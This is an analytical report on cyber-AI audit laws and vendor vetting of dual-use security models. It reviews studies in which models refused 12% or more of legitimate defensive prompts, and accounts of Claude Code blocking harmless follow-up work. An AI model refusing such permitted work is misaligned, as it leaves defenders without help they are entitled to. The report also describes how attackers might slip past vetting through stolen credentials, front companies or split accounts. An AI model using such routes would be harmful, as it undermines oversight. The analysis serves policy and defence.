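Illinois's AI audit requirement applies to developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *Show Your Work* adds that New York dropped a similar requirement from its law after months of negotiation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither New York's law nor California's law on frontier developers requires independent audits.

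Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bank would fall outside the definition if it only used Claude, whatever its revenue.

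The Illinois Act's use of the word "deploy" could mislead a company that uses someone else's model. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software, as Anthropic does when it sells access to Claude. The bank only uses Claude, so it doesn't deploy it under the Act. A security company that builds Claude into a product wouldn't have to hire an auditor under the Act either, unless it also trained a frontier model and had the necessary revenue.

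The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risk, including the framework the developer must publish. The Act sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A tester who quietly examines the wrong company's server would fall far below the threshold.

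Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. From 2028, a deployer may learn something about its vendor's internal controls from these reports, but they will not cover the deployer's own controls. The deployer could also copy some of the Act's safeguards into a contract with its own auditor. The Act bars payment that depends on the result, and it lets the developer require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking copies. The rule on sensitive material would suit an audit that involves working exploits.

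#### California AB 1405 and SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. The first, whose text CalMatters reproduces in *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

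The Californian law probably would not cover an audit of ENG-014 against Anthropic's terms and Reid's permission, because those are private requirements. It might apply if a deployer in California asked the auditor to check controls that a state law requires. Its application to internal auditors may be less clear. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which doesn't obviously describe an employee, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". A company planning to rely on internal audit to comply with Californian law should get advice on this before 2029.

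AB 1405 also contains independence rules that would improve any audit of model use. Registered auditors may not assess controls that they designed or operated, or assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for its subject. Their reports must describe anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence. If a deployer's vendor has deleted the prompts, that disclosure could matter as much as the findings. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a deployer covered by the law should agree in advance how the auditor will store any dangerous material.

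The law tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests that legislators knew some might be missing. Under an earlier version of SB 813, a state agency would have published safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The more modest enacted version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards.

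The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary, and the text doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to undergo a covered audit or hire one of the designated organisations. Deployers still have a reason to watch what the agency publishes, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant's audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant to the case, though it doesn't decide it.

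## Do these requirements prevent misuse, and what do they cost defenders?

An audit can show that one organisation followed its vendor's rules, but not whether those rules keep attackers away from the strongest models or how much legitimate security work they hold up. The evidence on both questions is thin, and most of it concerns the effect on defenders.

### The case for knowing who the user is

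Before vendors set up their programmes, Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should keep potentially dangerous models on their own servers and let people use them remotely. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. People can copy a downloaded model, pass it on and retrain it to remove its safeguards. With a hosted model, the developer can vet users, give them different levels of access, monitor their use, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw any capability that turns out to be unsafe.

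Identity checks strengthen these controls. A tester who has shown a passport knows that the vendor can trace an attack to them, which should deter some people. The vendor can also compare what customers do with what they said they would do. If a team approved for malware analysis starts probing a hospital's network, the vendor has reason to investigate. Bans also work better when a banned user needs a new identity to return, not just a new email address.

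Banks call this kind of vetting "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed it for companies that rent out the computing power to train large models. Customers above a threshold would identify themselves, the people who ultimately control them and the purpose of the work. The proposal didn't cover people who only use a finished model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, extended the idea to users of dual-use models, with checks over time that their queries match their stated purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposed ordinary identity verification for moderate-risk subjects and professional certification for high-risk ones.

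*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) puts more weight on giving defenders a lead over attackers. It describes policies ranging from promoting wide access to low-risk tools, through managed access, to restricting the most dangerous tools to a few defenders. Project Glasswing began near the strict end of this range. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts this kind of closed group with OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI said was scaling to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

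Shevlane also answered the objection that this arrangement gives AI companies too much power, since they decide who gets a valuable tool and profit from selling it. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. In late 2026 the vendors still write most of those rules, although the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier.

### How the checks can fail

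Verifying an account holder doesn't stop someone else from stealing a tester's credentials and benefiting from the tester's good record. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make theft harder, but they don't stop misuse by an insider, whose identity is genuine. The group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April is said to have included a contractor.

False applications are another weakness, and they might develop as evasion of banking rules did. Egan and Heim recount that criminals hid behind shell companies, which have real registrations but conceal their owners, and split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold for US banks. An attacker could similarly apply through a front company, or divide an attack among several accounts and vendors. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, but warn that US antitrust law may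 restrict what competitors can tell each other.

Compliance also depended on enforcement. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Complying with financial-crime rules also became expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in 2022.

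OpenAI states on its application form that its vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with its other safeguards. Such safeguards can also fail. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports that after Anthropic approved him for dual-use work, Claude Opus 4.7 fulfilled a request that his approval expressly excluded. This was one practitioner's experience in April, under a version of the programme that Anthropic has since replaced, so it can't show how common such failures were or whether they still happen.

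### What OpenAI's response rates measure

The clearest published figures come from OpenAI's August post introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how often each model responded to requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. Each model ran at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

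| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* repeats most of these figures, but all the figures come from OpenAI's own test. The post doesn't give the number of requests. A response may still contain code that doesn't work.

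The figures measure how useful the models are to approved users. Researchers had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the newer model refused far less often. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on these requests, so nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals must have come from its training rather than the outer guardrails that Blue removed. Blue may still help with the work OpenAI recommends it for, such as incident response and code review, which this test doesn't cover.

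The test provides little evidence about whether the requirements prevent misuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95% score would be the same even if half its users were criminals, and someone who stole a working Red account would presumably be refused as rarely as its owner. The 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol is more relevant, because it suggests that an unapproved person who asks directly usually won't get help. But attackers often disguise their requests, and OpenAI doesn't describe any disguised requests in the test.

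### How often do models refuse defenders?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts, all from the defending side of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%.

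The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Stating one's authorisation seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers often make them. To test this, they removed the claims and resubmitted the prompts, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they describe rewriting only the prompts that a model had refused. If so, the rate couldn't have risen,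 and some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

The study probably overstates refusals as well. Its software searched answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and counted vague advice as a refusal. In a sample of 200 answers, the software found refusals in 50% and human reviewers in 35%. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models refuse defenders today.

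Other tests found very few refusals. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded six in 648 attempts (0.93%) to have models write or revise exploits. It counted a refusal only when the model clearly didn't attempt the task, a much stricter definition than Campbell and colleagues used. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals across 400 runs on four models when the work was presented as an authorised penetration test.

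Together, these studies suggest that a claim of authorisation has no dependable effect. It may lead a model to refuse an honest student, yet an attacker who makes the same claim may still get help. That supports checking permission outside the conversation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that models ignore stated intent and decide by comparing what the answer would add to an attack with its value to defenders. This would stop penalising people for explaining themselves, but it still wouldn't establish who owned the target.

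Defenders were still complaining in 2026. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had begun blocking exploit work that it had accepted days earlier. If something earlier in a conversation had triggered the safeguards, they could block even a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to start again without the context they had built up. Helton was first blocked when he asked about new configuration options in Git, the version-control tool. In August, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. These accounts show that the problem outlasted the models of 2024, but they don't give a current refusal rate.

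### Delays, wrong rejections and small teams

Approval could be quick under Anthropic's old single-level programme. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the researcher within three hours. Helton waited a few days. Anthropic now warns that approval for Red Team Access may take longer than its two-week target. A testing firm could lose a contract over a delay that long.

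AppSec Santa guesses that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a particular organisation, such as published research or credited vulnerabilities. If so, a skilled tester whose employer keeps their work confidential could have trouble qualifying. Anthropic said in a July version of its programme page that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It now lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises doing so if they have stronger evidence.

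Individuals can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A two-person testing firm may qualify, but it has to pay for hardware keys, managed devices and background checks that a bank probably already has. A team that can't let the vendor retain its clients' data may be unable to take part.

*Asymmetry by Design* concedes that strict limits deny defenders some of the benefit. Under its approach, an organisation generally needs better security to get a stronger model, so those with the weakest defences tend to get access last. One remedy it proposes is for a government or other operator to keep the strongest system and use it to test other organisations' networks. The managed services that both vendors now approve work similarly. A small clinic could get a test from an approved firm without applying for anything, but it would have to pay and wait its turn.

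Nationality rules exclude other defenders. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China or Russia and bars companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. A Chinese router maker therefore can't use Mythos to find flaws in its own products, even if most of the people at risk from those flaws live outside China.

### Did early access help the first partners?

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used that exclusion as a natural experiment. He compared the vulnerabilities disclosed by 13 early members of Project Glasswing with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms, which never had access. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members more than doubled their disclosures after the launch. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to fix flaws reported to them.

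Mosk found no sign that publishing so many flaws helped attackers. The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or about two thirds. In a comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws didn't change. But the exploited share can fall just because firms disclose more flaws. If a firm doubles its disclosures and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. Mosk's results are therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that they prevented any.

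The restriction also changed the work of outside researchers, who look for flaws for bounties and didn't have Mythos. Those who had worked only on members' software before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were just as likely to stay active. Users of that other software may have benefited. The number of reported flaws doesn't show whether the researchers earned less.

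Mosk acknowledges that his comparison has limits. Anthropic chose the members, the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and a published fix doesn't protect users who haven't installed it. The study also tests the benefit of giving a powerful model to a few large companies, not how well vetting keeps attackers out.

### Can attackers use open-weight models instead?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it to refuse fewer requests. If such models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, vetting inconveniences honest users while attackers switch to open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

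AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and got about as far in the network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. DeepSeek's gap on that test may therefore exceed AISI's range.

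The open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests, and the models were cheap to use. A long run of the network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

These results make the substitution argument strong for older capabilities, because refusing someone what the best models could do last winter achieves little once an equivalent is free to download. The argument is weaker for the newest models. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. At a lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Mosk cites US government scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports a later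 evaluation by the British and US institutes in which Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 did not refuse to assist with offensive work.

Restriction therefore seems to delay attackers' access to comparable models by months, perhaps longer for the most capable ones, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. The large companies in Mosk's study kept up with their repairs, but by 2 November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Attackers who get a comparable model next year may find many of the others still unpatched.

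Defenders can also switch to an unrestricted model. A small team that a vendor turns away can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, without sending its clients' code to anyone, but it then has to work with a weaker model than the restricted one its larger competitors use.

### The figures that would settle the matter

Anyone trying to judge these programmes would need figures on what happens to applicants and approved users.

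| Figure | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed misuse, as a share of approved users | Whether attackers get through the checks | It leaves out misuse that nobody detected |
| Withdrawals of access, with reasons | Whether the vendor enforces its terms | A high number could reflect poor vetting or good monitoring |
| Rejections that a second review found wrong | How often vetting shuts out honest defenders | It leaves out people who never applied |
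| Waiting times, by tier and size of applicant | How much delay the process causes | An average can hide a few very long waits |

Anthropic's programme page gives target times for reviews but none of these figures. OpenAI's application form and August announcement also omit them. The companies may publish some elsewhere, for example in reports on misuse. Anthropic does publish a detailed count of the flaws its models have found, which is a measure of defensive work.

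The figures would be more useful with a comparison group. A vendor could report the rates of confirmed cyber misuse among approved and ordinary customers, though it monitors the two groups differently. Deterrence would still be hard to measure, because nobody can count the attackers who decided not to apply.

An outside reviewer could examine random samples of rejected applications and approved customers. The samples would have to be large, as in an audit of sessions. Even if the reviewer found no attackers among 300 approved customers, a programme of 3,000 could still include 30 attackers using models with reduced safeguards.
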